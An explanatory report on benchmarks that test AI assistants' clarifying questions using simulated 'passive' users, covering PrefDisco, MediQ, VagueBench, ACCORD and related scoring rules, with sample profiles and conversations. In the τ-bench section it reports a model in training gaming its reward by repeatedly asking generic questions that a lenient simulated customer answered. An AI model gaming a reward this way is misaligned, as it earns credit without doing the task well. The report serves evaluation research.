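# Testing whether AI systems ask good clarifying questions, using simulated users who volunteer little

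## Clarifying questions, hidden preferences and simulated users

People who make the same request to an AI assistant can need quite different answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and evidence-based treatment protocols, and the other is a patient with no medical background who wants simple guidance in plain language. Neither mentions their background or the kind of answer they want, so an assistant with no record of earlier conversations with them must either guess or ask.

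A clarifying question is one an assistant asks before answering, to get information the request left out. One way to test how well an assistant asks such questions is to have it talk to a simulated user, a program that plays the human side of the conversation.

### What a request can leave out

A request to book a flight may lack a travel date. This is missing task information, because the assistant cannot complete the booking without the date and anyone who reads the request can see that it is missing. *QuestBench* tests only this case, using reasoning problems that each lack a single fact, such as the value of one variable in a school arithmetic exercise. The model has to choose, from several questions, the one that would supply the missing fact. In the original tests, models did very well on the arithmetic but scored only 40 to 50% on the logic and planning problems.

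Any competent assistant could answer the back-pain request correctly and completely as it stands, so it has no gap of that sort. It does leave out the person's preferences about the answer, such as its depth, tone and use of examples. Finding out a particular person's preferences by asking is called preference elicitation. The two kinds of gap sometimes overlap. Whether the person is a therapist is a fact, but it matters here because it implies what kind of answer they would like.

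Fuller requests would help, but they are hard to write. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* that a person would have to identify which features of a good answer matter, weigh them against each other and foresee how they will apply in unusual cases. Someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their own serve, and may not realize they haven't said which.

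### One test conversation

In current tests, the simulated user is usually a language model prompted to play a particular person. The prompt includes a hidden profile of preferences or details that the assistant can't see. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that turns ten existing problem sets into conversations with such users, represents the profile as a list of triples. Each triple contains an attribute (such as the amount of jargon), the value the user prefers (little jargon) and a weight for how much the attribute matters to the user. The weights add up to 1. Each profile is specific to both a person and a problem, because the same person may want exact medical terms when studying for an exam and plain words when ill.

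One published conversation shows how a test proceeds. The simulated user is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old designer of traditional flower arrangements in Hanoi. Her profile for this problem lists 23 preferences. Eight share the highest importance, including a detailed explanation, a visual presentation and the chance to work through parts of the problem herself. Comparisons with gardening rank a little lower, and references to her culture rank last. The assistant, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, receives only a competition mathematics problem. At a school party, 60% of the guests are girls and 40% of all the guests enjoy dancing. After 20 more boys arrive, all of whom enjoy dancing, girls make up 58% of the guests. The task is to find how many guests now enjoy dancing.

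At each turn the assistant can ask a question or give its answer. The question budget is the maximum number of questions or turns the test allows. Li and colleagues set it at five turns to reflect the limited attention of real users. Haiku first asked whether the user wanted to go through the solution step by step or get guidance on how to approach the problem. The user replied, "Step by step." Haiku then asked the user to confirm the two percentages in the problem, and the user replied, "Yes." It stopped asking questions and solved the problem with part of the budget unused. The test program then told it to write a complete final answer that fitted what it had learned about the user.

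A language-model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was given the profile and rated how well that answer fit each preference in it. The weighted average was 2.56 out of 5. Haiku scored 2.82 when it answered the same problem without asking anything, and 4.06 when it had the full profile from the start. The answer written with the full profile greeted Lan in Vietnamese and replaced the students in the problem with flowers in a bouquet. All three answers gave the correct number, 252.

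Asking therefore made the answer slightly worse. The first question revealed one of the 23 preferences, for a step-by-step answer, which the answer without questions had already met. The second asked for task information that was already in the request. The new answer also left out the arithmetic check that had ended the earlier one. In its notes, the judge had given the earlier answer some credit for that check, as support for trial and error, and it found the new explanation less detailed.

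Some of the difference may be noise in the grading. The judge raised the mark for connection to the real world from 1 to 3, even though both answers described the same party in much the same way. Li and colleagues present the conversation as an example of failure, and the model they used is now well behind the frontier, so the conversation doesn't show how often assistants fail.

### Why researchers simulate the user

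Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, define user simulation as modelling how a user behaves and makes decisions within an interactive system. They formalise the simulator as a function that takes the task, the system, what is known about the user and the interaction history, and returns the user's next action. In a test of clarifying questions, that action is a reply.

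More familiar testing methods do not suit this task well. A fixed collection of inputs and correct outputs is easy to reuse, but it contains replies only to questions its makers foresaw, and an assistant may ask others. Studies with people solve this problem, but Balog and Zhai point to the cost of recruiting participants from the right population and to learning effects. People behave differently when they repeat an experiment, so nobody can rerun the study exactly or add a later system to the comparison. Companies can also observe the users of a live product. However, they have little control over who those users are, and a poor experimental system may leave a bad impression on them.

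Simulated users are available at any time and in any number. For *PrefDisco*, Li and colleagues built 10,000 scenarios and evaluated 21 models, which would be a very large undertaking with human participants. Researchers can also use the same user profile to test every model, including future ones. The language model simulating the user may word its replies differently each time, but the profile stays the same.

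The profile also fixes what the user is supposed to want before the conversation begins, so a judge can check the final answer against it. Studies with real people have no such answer key. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li and colleagues let a model question each participant for five minutes, then had the participants label fresh cases themselves, such as 16 newspaper and magazine articles or 28 situations in which someone wants to steal a loaf of bread. They measured how well a model could predict the labels from the conversation. This is slower, but the labels come from the person whose preferences are in question, whereas a hidden profile is correct only because its writers declared it so.

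### From CoSearcher to MediQ

Another reason to simulate users is that people who take part in a study may be more patient and more helpful than those who will later use the product. For this reason, *CoSearcher* (Salle, Malmasi and colleagues, 2022), which extends a 2021 paper, introduced a simulated user whose patience and helpfulness the experimenter can adjust. It was the first of the two systems from which today's passive simulated users derive.

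The simulations cover web search, where a user types a vague query such as "Korean language" with one specific intent in mind, and the search system tries to find that intent by proposing candidates. Patience is the number of turns after which the user gives up. Cooperativeness is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the user adds something useful when rejecting a candidate. At 0 the user answers only "yes" or "no", while at 1 every "no" comes with a hint, which the program takes from answers that crowd workers wrote earlier. In one simulated conversation with a partly cooperative user, the system asks about translating Korean and then about learning and teaching it, and gets a bare "no" each time. When it proposes a bilingual dictionary, the user rejects this too but reveals the intent by adding that they just want a few common Korean phrases.

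Salle and colleagues scored the search results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant result always ranks first, one half if it always ranks second, and so on. The vague query alone scored 0.294. With a fully cooperative user who had patience for three turns, and a short list of candidates written in advance, the score rose to 0.400. With up to 216 candidates per query, drawn from a search engine's automatic suggestions, it reached only 0.344. In this harder case, the system performed best only when the user was both patient and cooperative.

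A bare "no" was hard to use because it is ambiguous. If the system proposes a broad topic and the user says "no", the topic may be wrong, or it may be right but too general. When Salle and colleagues had the system move away from candidates similar to the one just rejected, results on the large candidate set got worse, apparently because the rejected topic was more often too general than wrong.

Salle and colleagues concede that two settings in the simulator may look unrealistically simple, but argue that these settings directly produce the behaviour a search system can observe. A more practical weakness is the component that decides whether a proposal matches the user's intent. It scored 0.63 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and the simulated user sometimes accepted a proposal that was only close to what the user wanted.

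Later search simulators kept this idea but implemented it differently. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* introduced a simulated user that uses GPT-2, an early language model, to write answers from a description of what the user is looking for. *Exploiting Simulated User Feedback for Conversational Search* (2023) made patience a counter that drops after each turn in which the user has to give feedback. The conversation ends when the counter reaches zero or the user is satisfied, so the question budget is part of the simulated user rather than a rule of the test.

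The second precursor, *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), adapts medical exam questions, each of which gives a full description of a patient followed by several possible answers. The assistant plays a doctor's aide and is given only the patient's age, gender and main complaint. A simulated patient has the whole record and uses it to answer the assistant's questions. At each turn, the assistant decides whether to ask another question or choose an answer.

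A simulated patient that invents symptoms would ruin such a test, so Li and colleagues compared three designs. The simplest gives a language model the record and the question and lets it respond. The second adds an instruction to use only the record and to decline when the record has no answer. The third breaks the record into single facts, and the patient replies by selecting those relevant to the question. The researchers checked each design for factuality (whether the record supports every statement in the reply) and relevance (whether the reply answers the assistant's question).

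Li and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the assistants, and found that prompting them to ask questions lowered their accuracy by 11.3% compared with answering at once from the same limited information. Much of the difficulty was in deciding when to stop asking. Making a model estimate its confidence before each decision improved accuracy by 22.3%, but this was still 10.3% short of what the models achieved with the full record. These figures describe the state of the art in 2024, and all of the models are now several generations old.

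Li and colleagues modeled the passive user in *PrefDisco* on the *MediQ* patient. This user answers the assistant's questions factually and adds no further details. The two tests share a first author, but they hide different kinds of information. The *MediQ* patient's record holds task information, and a good assistant can use medical knowledge to decide what to ask about next, such as the onset of the pain or the family history. *PrefDisco* hides the user's preferences, and no comparable body of knowledge guides questions about those. For example, nothing about a problem on percentages suggests that the person asking would like to hear about flowers. *MediQ* also scores the assistant against the answer key of a medical examination, while *PrefDisco* relies on a language-model judge.

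## What a passive user is, and how it differs from other difficult users

A passive user is a simulated user who gives brief, truthful replies and volunteers nothing. In a test, a reply is truthful if it agrees with the user's hidden profile. The user answers any question the profile has an answer to, but a preference stays hidden unless the assistant asks about it.

The passive user is named for the fourth condition, but a test needs the other three as well. Suppose a man with back pain has two preferences in his profile, plain language and exercises he can do at home. When the assistant asks about language, he has to say that he wants it plain, or a good question would gain the assistant nothing. He must not also mention the exercises, or the assistant would benefit from a question it never asked. The main reason to keep his replies short is that a language model writing a whole paragraph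 in character can easily reveal a second preference. He still answers in ordinary language. Li and colleagues explain in *PrefDisco* that "passive" refers to how little the user shares, not the format of the reply.

### The two *PrefDisco* prompts

Li and colleagues produce this behaviour by prompting a language model to play a "passive and economical" person who makes as little effort as possible. The prompt supplies a persona and the conversation so far, followed by four instructions.

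The first is to stay in character by answering the question and then stopping. The second is to consult the persona and give an "atomic" answer, the smallest fact that answers the question, with no context, opinions or questions in return. In the sample reasoning that accompanies the prompt, the assistant has asked about the user's background, and the user decides to state only their profession. An assistant that learns only that someone arranges flowers for a living must guess how this should affect an explanation of percentages, or ask another question.

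The third instruction forbids the user to volunteer anything and leaves it to the assistant to follow up. The fourth lets the user state a preference only in reply to a direct question, such as whether they would like a simple or a detailed explanation. The example reply is "I prefer a simple one."

From a reply of this kind, the assistant learns what the user wants but not how much they care about it. Le Thi Lan, the florist with the school-party problem, has a value of 4 out of 5 for both her preferred format and traditional methods of learning. The format has the highest importance in her profile and traditional methods nearly the lowest, so the format counts about two and a half times as much in the final score. She would sound equally keen on both in atomic answers, so the assistant would have to ask about importance as well to find the difference.

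Li and colleagues also wrote a prompt for a collaborative user, which this report calls a cooperative user. This user gives full answers with context and volunteers their preferences, goals and current understanding. If an answer is good but could be better, they ask a follow-up question, and once they are satisfied they end the conversation with a fixed signal. The passive prompt has no counterpart to these last two behaviours. A passive user does not complain about a poor explanation, and one sample of their reasoning reads, "This looks correct. I'm done." The assistant therefore misses both the hints a more engaged user would give before seeing a draft and the corrections they would make afterwards.

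The two prompts differ in reply length, how much the user volunteers, whether the user asks questions back, and how the conversation ends. If an assistant did better with the collaborative user, that result alone would not show which of these differences had helped. A clean test of volunteering would change only the instruction about volunteering.

### Whether the user can see the graded preferences

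A simulated user can report a preference truthfully only if the program has given it to them. The published passive prompt in *PrefDisco* has a single field for the persona and none for the preferences. In the benchmark's prompts for generating preferences, the persona is a biography with details such as age, occupation, hobbies, personality and learning style. A language model produces the graded preferences in a later step, by assigning values and importance for one particular problem.

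Some evidence suggests that the persona field contains both. The prompt for the oracle condition, in which the assistant receives the full profile before answering, has a field of the same name and also lacks a separate field for preferences. In Li and colleagues' formal description of the task, the user also replies with their own value for the attribute in question. But the paper does not state explicitly what the simulated user receives, and Lan's two replies, "Step by step." and "Yes.", fit either reading.

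A simulated user who has only a persona's biography could give answers that contradict the profile used for judging. Another persona in *PrefDisco*, Dmitri Volkov, surveys archaeological sites and has amateur radio as a hobby. For a problem in number theory, his profile asks for comparisons with precision tools but marks comparisons with technical equipment as "Not needed", which nobody could work out from his biography. If the assistant asked whether comparisons with technical equipment would help, a simulated user with only the biography would probably say yes. The assistant would then include them, and the judge would assess its answer against a profile that says they aren't needed.

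That item is the least important in Dmitri's profile, so one such mistake would have little effect, but the same mistake could happen with any other item. The user would then still be passive, but its answers would not be reliably true, and some of the assistant's apparent failures would be disagreements between the language model that wrote the profile and another that guessed at its contents.

Bose and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests of CAPE, a method for choosing which preferences to ask about. Their passive prompt has one field for the persona and another for the preferences, with rules for three kinds of question. If a question matches a listed preference, the user gives a short, direct answer based on that preference's value. If it matches no listed preference but relates to the user's background, the user gives a reasonable short answer that suits the persona. If it relates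 to neither the list nor the persona, the user must not make up a preference and instead deflects, either by claiming no strong preference or by leaving the choice to the assistant.

This third rule makes the user more natural, since a nurse who is asked whether she knows medical terms should not reply that she has no preference. It also lets the model playing the user improvise. In one published conversation, the user is Piotr Nowakowski, a meticulous maker of stringed instruments, and the task is a psychiatry question. His profile for the task lists two preferences, having the symptoms grouped into recognizable patterns and taking in the information at his own pace. The assistant asks him to rate five other things from 1 to 5. He deflects four times, but gives a focus on preventing errors a 5.

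Error prevention is not one of his two listed preferences. The model may have inferred it from his meticulous character, as the third rule allows. Or the prompt may have included it, and the researchers may have later dropped it when they removed very common and very rare preferences from the benchmark. Either way, the assistant received a clear answer that would earn it no credit for either listed preference.

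The two passive prompts also differ in how much of the conversation the simulated user sees. The *PrefDisco* prompt includes all of it, while Bose and colleagues' template includes only the current question. Their user can't see what it has already said, so only the persona and the list can keep its answers consistent.

### Other ways of being difficult

A person can be hard to question for many reasons besides saying little. The table gives invented replies to the question "How much medical detail would you like?" from people with the same back pain. All of them except the undecided user want little detail and would also like exercises to do at home.

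| User | Reply | How this differs from a passive user |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | "Not much." | |
| Cooperative | "Not much. I have no medical training, and I'd mainly like exercises I can do at home." | Adds a preference that the assistant did not ask about |
| Rambling | "Good question! My neighbour had a bad back for years, and he read everything he could find." | Talks at length without answering |
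| Evasive | "Does it matter?" | Has a preference and withholds it when asked |
| Impatient | No reply | Has left the conversation |
| Undecided | "I don't know." | Has no settled preference to report |
| Dishonest | "As much as you've got." | Contradicts the profile |
| Inconsistent | "Not much", and two turns later, "Why is there no anatomy in this?" | Gives the assistant two incompatible accounts |

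Users who write more often volunteer more, but not always. The rambling user writes more than the cooperative one would need to and reveals nothing. A terse user could reply "Not much. Exercises, please." and volunteer a preference in four words. A test that controlled only the number of words would allow that reply.

Patience is also a separate trait, and *CoSearcher* sets it separately from cooperativeness. The passive user in *PrefDisco* says little but never gives up. They would answer a fifth dull question as readily as the first, and only the test limits how long the conversation can run. A real person who wanted to spend as little effort as possible might well quit after the second question.

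The passive user also knows their own preferences unusually well. Li and colleagues motivate *PrefDisco* partly by pointing out that people often cannot put their needs into words, yet their passive user is supposed to answer any direct question about a preference immediately and correctly. This makes the user convenient for testing whether an assistant asks about the right things, but not for testing whether it can help someone who has never thought about how they like mathematics explained. Bose and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, which does not help users form preferences they have not yet considered.

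### Cases that test the definition

Suppose an assistant asks, "Would you like a short answer in plain words, with no anatomy and a few exercises?" and the user replies, "Yes." The reply confirms four preferences, but the user is still passive because all the content came from the question. Lan's "Yes" to Haiku's question about the percentages in her problem revealed no preference. Whether a user is passive therefore depends on whether the reply goes beyond the question, not on how much information it contains. Judging this requires a rule for deciding what each question covers.

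The undecided user is harder to classify. "I don't know" is truthful, brief and responsive, and it volunteers nothing. But this kind of test depends on the user having a preference to find, and an undecided user's profile would have to record that they have not made up their mind. Bose and colleagues' second deflection, "I'm not sure, whatever you think is best", sounds undecided, but their prompt uses it for questions that match nothing on the list. An assistant cannot distinguish these two situations by the wording. It should move to another topic if the user is indifferent, but it might do better to show an undecided user two short sample answers and ask which one they like.

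Someone who stops replying may have been a passive user until then. They still volunteer nothing, but they no longer answer matching questions, so they fail the third condition. The assistant's task also changes, because it now has to judge how many questions a person will tolerate. A fixed question budget largely removes the need for that judgment.

Contradiction breaks the first condition, unless the person has changed their mind. In *PrefDisco*, a person's preferences can change from one problem to the next but stay fixed within a conversation. If a simulated user says they want little jargon and later asks for more, the most likely explanation is that the language model playing the user has made a mistake. An assistant that lost marks for following the first statement would be penalized only because of that mistake.

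The four conditions don't settle whether a passive user should correct a false premise in a question. Suppose the assistant says, "You mentioned that you like stories. Should I include one?" when the user never said that. A plain "No" is truthful about the preference but leaves the false claim uncorrected, and correcting it would mean volunteering something the assistant didn't ask for. Whoever writes the prompt has to decide which the user should do.

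### Two senses of "cooperative"

A user can cooperate by taking the initiative or by going along with what someone else asks. A passive user does only the second, answering every matching question truthfully, even if it is clumsy or earlier questions achieved little. The evasive user in the table does not cooperate in either way, and neither of the two passive prompts produces such a user. An assistant that does well with a passive user has therefore coped with a lack of initiative but has not been tested on reluctance.

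Users also vary in how much they volunteer. Bose and colleagues describe a cooperative user who adds one or two sentences to each answer, much less than the *PrefDisco* collaborator, who offers anything that might help. In a second published conversation, Piotr plays the passive user with a different questioner. He deflects four of the five questions with the same stock phrases as before. He answers the fifth, about his familiarity with medical diagnosis, by saying that he has a basic understanding but no medical training.

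The user never mentioned patterns or pace, the two things he wanted. He elaborates only on the topic he is asked about, which helped little here because the assistant kept choosing the wrong topics. The assistant also began each question by claiming, wrongly, that he had already mentioned the topic, and he never objected. In principle this user is more talkative than a passive one, but he revealed hardly any more in this conversation.

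### Users who reveal preferences indirectly or late

Other benchmarks differ in how users express their preferences. In *UserBench*, a test of travel-planning assistants, simulated users begin with an underspecified goal and reveal their preferences step by step, often indirectly. When the assistant asks about stops, a passive user who wants a direct flight says so, but an indirect user might say that running between gates on their last trip left them exhausted. The assistant then has to interpret the indirect reply and may need to ask another question to check its guess.

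In the original tests, the leading models gave answers that matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time on average. Even the most advanced models uncovered fewer than 30% of the user's preferences through active interaction. An assistant can miss a preference by never raising the topic or by misreading the user's hint. These figures combine both kinds of failure, and testing with a passive user helps to separate them.

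*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants, goes further by attaching notes to individual preferences in the simulated user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants protein powder. It must be free of dairy and gluten and cost no more than $45. The user would also prefer no genetically modified ingredients, with a note that their satisfaction is 4 out of 10 if it has any. They want strawberry flavour but will settle for vanilla if strawberry is unavailable. They also want a single pack of 19 servings, with the note "only reveal if value mentioned".

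The user leaves the first two kinds of preference, which *ACCORD* calls hard and soft underspecification, out of the opening request, so the assistant has to ask about them. Missing a hard preference lowers the score more than missing a soft one. *ACCORD* averages the scores for all the preferences, six in this scenario. A powder that contained dairy but was otherwise right would score 0 on one preference and 0.83 overall. A powder that missed only the soft preference would score 0.90 overall, if 4 out of 10 counts as 0.4. A passive user could hold either kind of preference and answer questions in the same way.

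The flavour is an unachievable preference, meaning that no product in the shop satisfies it. When the assistant asks, the user says strawberry. The assistant then has to discover that strawberry is unavailable and tell the user, who falls back on vanilla. This takes negotiation as well as elicitation, but the user is still close to passive, since they mention vanilla in response to what the assistant reports.

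The pack size, by contrast, is a triggered preference, which represents a wish that the user forms only on seeing what is available. If the assistant asks what size they want, the user is not supposed to reveal the answer, even though the instructions contain it. Once the assistant mentions a pack of 19 servings, the user says they want it, whether or not they were asked. This user is therefore less responsive than a passive user before the trigger and more forthcoming after it. To find such a preference, the assistant has to search the shop and present specific options, because even good questions will not reveal it on their own.

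In the original tests of five models, triggered and unachievable preferences were the hardest to satisfy. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since superseded), satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of the scenarios. Prompting the models to reason about their uncertainty and decide at each step whether to ask or act did not improve the results.

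## Deciding which questions get an answer

Every simulated user needs a disclosure rule that determines which hidden items it reveals in response to a question. Suppose the assistant asks the man with back pain, who wants plain language and exercises he can do at home, "How would you like me to explain this?" Under a strict rule, he reveals nothing because the question is too general to match either preference. Under a looser rule, he says he wants plain language, and under a very loose one, he also mentions the exercises. The score for the same question therefore depends partly on which rule the researchers chose.

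Different tasks may need different rules. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), a simulated user who wants help with a piece of writing gives the smallest fact that answers the question and never dictates text. A simulated user with a coding task answers the question but never pastes in the specification. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, uses a table that matches keywords in the question to set replies. If the assistant asks about order, for example, the user replies, "Sort it descending." Every model therefore gets the same reply to the same question, but fixed keywords can miss a question phrased in other words, so *ClarEval* checks for this in a separate experiment.

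### The rules of VagueBench

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller set of rules. Its benchmark, VagueBench, starts from more than 100,000 queries that people typed into a commercial AI assistant. The researchers kept 4,930 that were complete enough to answer without clarification. Language models then listed the goals and details in each query, on average 1.36 goals and 4.63 details, and wrote two vaguer versions of it.

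One person wanted a five-bullet summary of an article, focused on the economic implications. The "intent-vague" version of the request makes only the goal vague: "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications." The "fully vague" version is "Help me work on this article." On average, intent-vague queries keep 77% of the original information and fully vague ones keep 18.7%. The information removed in rewriting becomes the hidden profile.

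The hidden items are therefore details that a real person cared enough to type, whereas a language model invented the preferences in *PrefDisco*. But the vagueness is artificial, because the people who wrote these queries had already decided what they wanted and said so, while people who leave a detail out may not have decided on it.

In the sample prompt that Zhang and colleagues publish, the user says only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The profile hides five items. The user wants restaurant recommendations, near University Avenue, for a business meal, at around $120 per person, preferably with a private room. Each item comes with the topics that should bring it out and a ready-made reply. A language model, GLM-5.1, plays the user and follows five rules:

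1. If a question matches a hidden item in meaning, the user reveals that item. "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" brings out the budget, whether or not it contains a listed keyword.
2. If a question matches nothing, the user deflects with a reply drawn at random from a list that includes "I haven't decided yet", "you decide for me" and "no particular preference".
3. The user never volunteers an item. A question that comes close to several items but precisely matches only one brings out only that one. The researchers' example is "any requirements for your meal?", which reveals the business occasion and nothing else.
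4. The user reveals each item once. If the assistant asks about it again, the user repeats the answer or says they have already mentioned it, and the assistant gets no further credit.
5. If a question matches several items, the user reveals them all. "Which city and what occasion?" gets two answers.

Semantic matching makes the test fairer than a list of keywords does, but it requires a language model to decide many borderline cases. Borderline questions are common. In an audit of another simulator, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that assistants got most of the details they obtained by asking about a general topic, without naming the specific property.

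Under the rules for broad and multiple questions, an assistant can get more information by naming its topics. "Any requirements?" gets one item, while a message that lists location, occasion, budget and seating can get four. Zhang and colleagues included the fifth rule so that the simulator would not make an efficient question look inefficient by splitting up the reply. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) reverses the incentive by allowing the simulated user to answer only one point at a time.

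How the user should handle repeated questions is less clear. In their main text, Zhang and colleagues say the user deflects them, which conflicts with the fourth rule, and the sample prompt has no instruction about them. Suppose the user has said "around $120 per person" and the assistant later asks, "So about $120 each?" Under the fourth rule, the user confirms the figure, but a user who deflects might reply "no particular preference" and contradict what they said two turns earlier.

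### Three measures and a worked example

VagueBench first measures how often a model asks a question. A language-model judge labels the model's first message as a question or an answer. A full answer followed by a question, such as whether the user has other preferences, counts as an answer and ends the conversation.

For conversations in which the model does ask, the second measure is the number of hidden items it recovers per question:

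recovery rate = (goals recovered + details recovered) ÷ questions asked

Suppose an assistant asks the user who wants Japanese food four questions. It first asks whether they want restaurant recommendations, and they say yes. It then asks about the occasion and learns that this is a business meal. When it asks about food allergies, which match nothing in the profile, the user replies, "I don't have particular preferences." Finally, it asks about the budget and hears "around $120 per person." The assistant has recovered three of the five hidden items, missing University Avenue and the private room, for a rate of 0.75 items per question.

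If the assistant had asked about the occasion and the budget together, it would have recovered the same three items with three questions, for a rate of 1. It would also have scored 1 if it had asked only about the occasion and then answered, leaving four items hidden. The recovery rate therefore measures efficiency but not completeness, and it can exceed 1 if the assistant combines enough topics in one message.

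The third measure, coverage F1, compares the final answer with everything in the original query, including what the user said openly. It combines precision, the share of the items in the answer that the query supports, with recall, the share of the query's items that the answer covers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose Palo Alto and Japanese food count as two items, making seven in all. The assistant's answer includes those two and the three it recovered, but also assumes a table for two, which the user never mentioned. Five of its six items have support, so precision is 0.83. It covers five of the seven items in the query, so recall is 0.71. The F1 score is 0.77 and, unlike the recovery rate, penalizes both the missing private room and the invented party size.

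### Asking by default, by prompt and by training

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 250 queries in each version, with a limit of ten turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of asking a question first on vague queries, at 10.8% of the fully vague ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked first on 8% to 9% of both kinds of vague query, and the four open-weight models did so on no more than 3.6% of either kind.

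These figures describe the models' default behavior, since the models were told only that they were helpful assistants, not that they could ask questions. The scoring also counts a provisional answer followed by a question as a failure to ask, although such a reply is a sensible way to handle "Palo Alto Japanese food". Two human annotators judged that at least 96% of the vague queries they saw called for a question, but they could also see the complete versions, so they knew what was missing.

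The recovery rates of the untrained models are also based on very few conversations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 0.80 items per question on the fully vague queries, close to the best result in the study, but it asked questions in only nine conversations (3.6% of cases).

The researchers then tried to make one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more questions. One method was a prompt that let it ask questions one at a time when it judged them necessary. The other was a training method called DialogGRPO. For each training query, another language model proposed several questions at each point in the conversation, and the simulated user answered them. DialogGRPO rewarded each question for the items it recovered immediately and for the quality of the answers that the conversation could lead to afterwards. This trained Qwen to favor questions with higher rewards.

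| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks, complete queries | Asks, intent-vague | Asks, fully vague | Coverage F1, complete | Coverage F1, intent-vague | Coverage F1, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| With prompt | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| With DialogGRPO | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The prompt made Qwen ask clarifying questions far more often, but hardly more selectively. It asked them on 42.8% of the complete queries, which needed no clarification, and on only 38.4% of the intent-vague ones. The trained model was much better at distinguishing the two kinds of query.

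Zhang and colleagues attribute the trained model's higher coverage directly to asking, which is doubtful for the intent-vague queries. In their results, coverage rose by 0.15 on those queries and by 0.16 on the complete ones, where the trained model rarely asked. Training apparently also taught Qwen to write answers that mention more of the listed items. The prompted model gives cleaner evidence that asking helps, because its weights did not change. Its coverage rose by 0.12 on the fully vague queries and by only 0.01 on the complete ones.

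The trained model had also learned from the same simulated user that later tested it, so it may have picked up habits that suit the simulator's rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reward for items recovered at once, the recovery rate on intent-vague queries fell from 0.76 to 0.68. They explain that the model had lost its incentive to pack several items into one question. That incentive depends on the fifth rule. On AmbigQA, a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, training raised the share of questions on which Qwen asked for clarification from 1.1% to 16.3%. The habit of asking therefore carried over, but much more weakly than the VagueBench results would suggest.

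### "Anything else I should know?"

If the simulated user treats a broad question, such as "Anything else I should know?", as a match for every hidden item, the assistant can get the whole profile by asking it once, without having to work out what to ask. If the user reveals only one item at a time, the assistant can still get the rest by repeating the question.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, saw this happen during training. They worked with τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline, and added a small language model that could put clarifying questions to the customer. They rewarded each question by how much the exchange raised the probability that the model assigned to the customer's true goal:

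reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)

Averaging these log probabilities over the words and word fragments in the goal keeps long goals comparable with short ones. In one example, a customer wants to exchange her sneakers and pay with a gift card. A question about the payment method brought out the card number, which was part of the goal, and scored 0.65. A question that only asked her to confirm the exchange scored −0.05.

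The usual simulated customer in τ-bench is told to reveal information gradually. In preliminary experiments, it tended to respond to a generic question by revealing the next part of its goal. The model being trained soon learned to ask such questions repeatedly. They earned high rewards because the replies made the goal easier to predict, but the strategy failed in more complex situations where the model had to ask about a precise requirement.

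Deng and colleagues responded with a stricter prompt for the simulated customer used in training. When the assistant asks whether there is anything else, this customer replies "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or tells the assistant to be more specific. They kept the usual, more lenient customer for testing.

The resulting model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. With it, the average success rate across five agents was 27.3%, compared with 23.6% when no clarifying questions were asked. These results do not show how much the strict prompt contributed, because the published comparisons vary the reward but not the simulated user.

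The strict prompt also produces both true and false replies. For example, "No, that's all" is false if the customer has not yet mentioned her gift card. This may do little harm in training, where the reply is meant to discourage vague questions, but in a test it would penalize an assistant for believing the user.

Other simulated users withhold information without denying that it exists. The user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* answers a request for more details with "What specifically do you need?" One of the user prompts in *InfoPO* (2026) includes a similar instruction to say politely that a question is too vague. That user is otherwise active, praising good questions and volunteering extra information when the assistant is making progress.

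### When a deflection is false

A strict disclosure rule can also penalize good questions. If the simulator fails to match a reasonable question to the relevant item in the profile and replies "No particular preference," the answer is false because the simulated user has one.

VagueBench matches questions by meaning, which guards against the simplest cases. If a user wants Japanese food and the assistant asks what they can afford, the user should mention the $120 budget. The risk is greater with questions that are relevant but less exact. The topics listed for the private room are ambience, seating and private rooms, so "What sort of place are you after?" could reasonably count as a question about ambience. If GLM-5.1 doesn't classify it that way, the user says they have no particular preference, even though they want a private room.

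The paper's example of a broad question leads to the same problem. "Any requirements for your meal?" covers the price and the private room at least as well as it covers the occasion, but the user mentions only the business meal, which is a true but incomplete answer. The natural follow-up is "Anything else?", which doesn't precisely match any of the remaining items, so under the second rule the user deflects. All three deflections in the sample prompt would be misleading, because the user does have preferences and has thought about them. "You decide for me" is perhaps the worst, because it could lead the assistant to choose a table in the main dining room and then lose marks for it.

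Read literally, the second rule also applies to anything the user has already said openly, such as wanting Japanese food. That isn't a hidden item, so the question "You'd like Japanese food, is that right?" matches nothing and should be deflected. GLM-5.1 might answer yes anyway, since its prompt also includes an instruction to reply like a real user.

An assistant can do well in this test by ignoring such denials and asking about price, location and seating one after another, which would be tiresome for a person who really has no further requirements. The problem would disappear if the simulated user had a separate reply for questions that are relevant but too broad. It could then ask the assistant to be more specific, and keep "no particular preference" for subjects that the profile doesn't mention.

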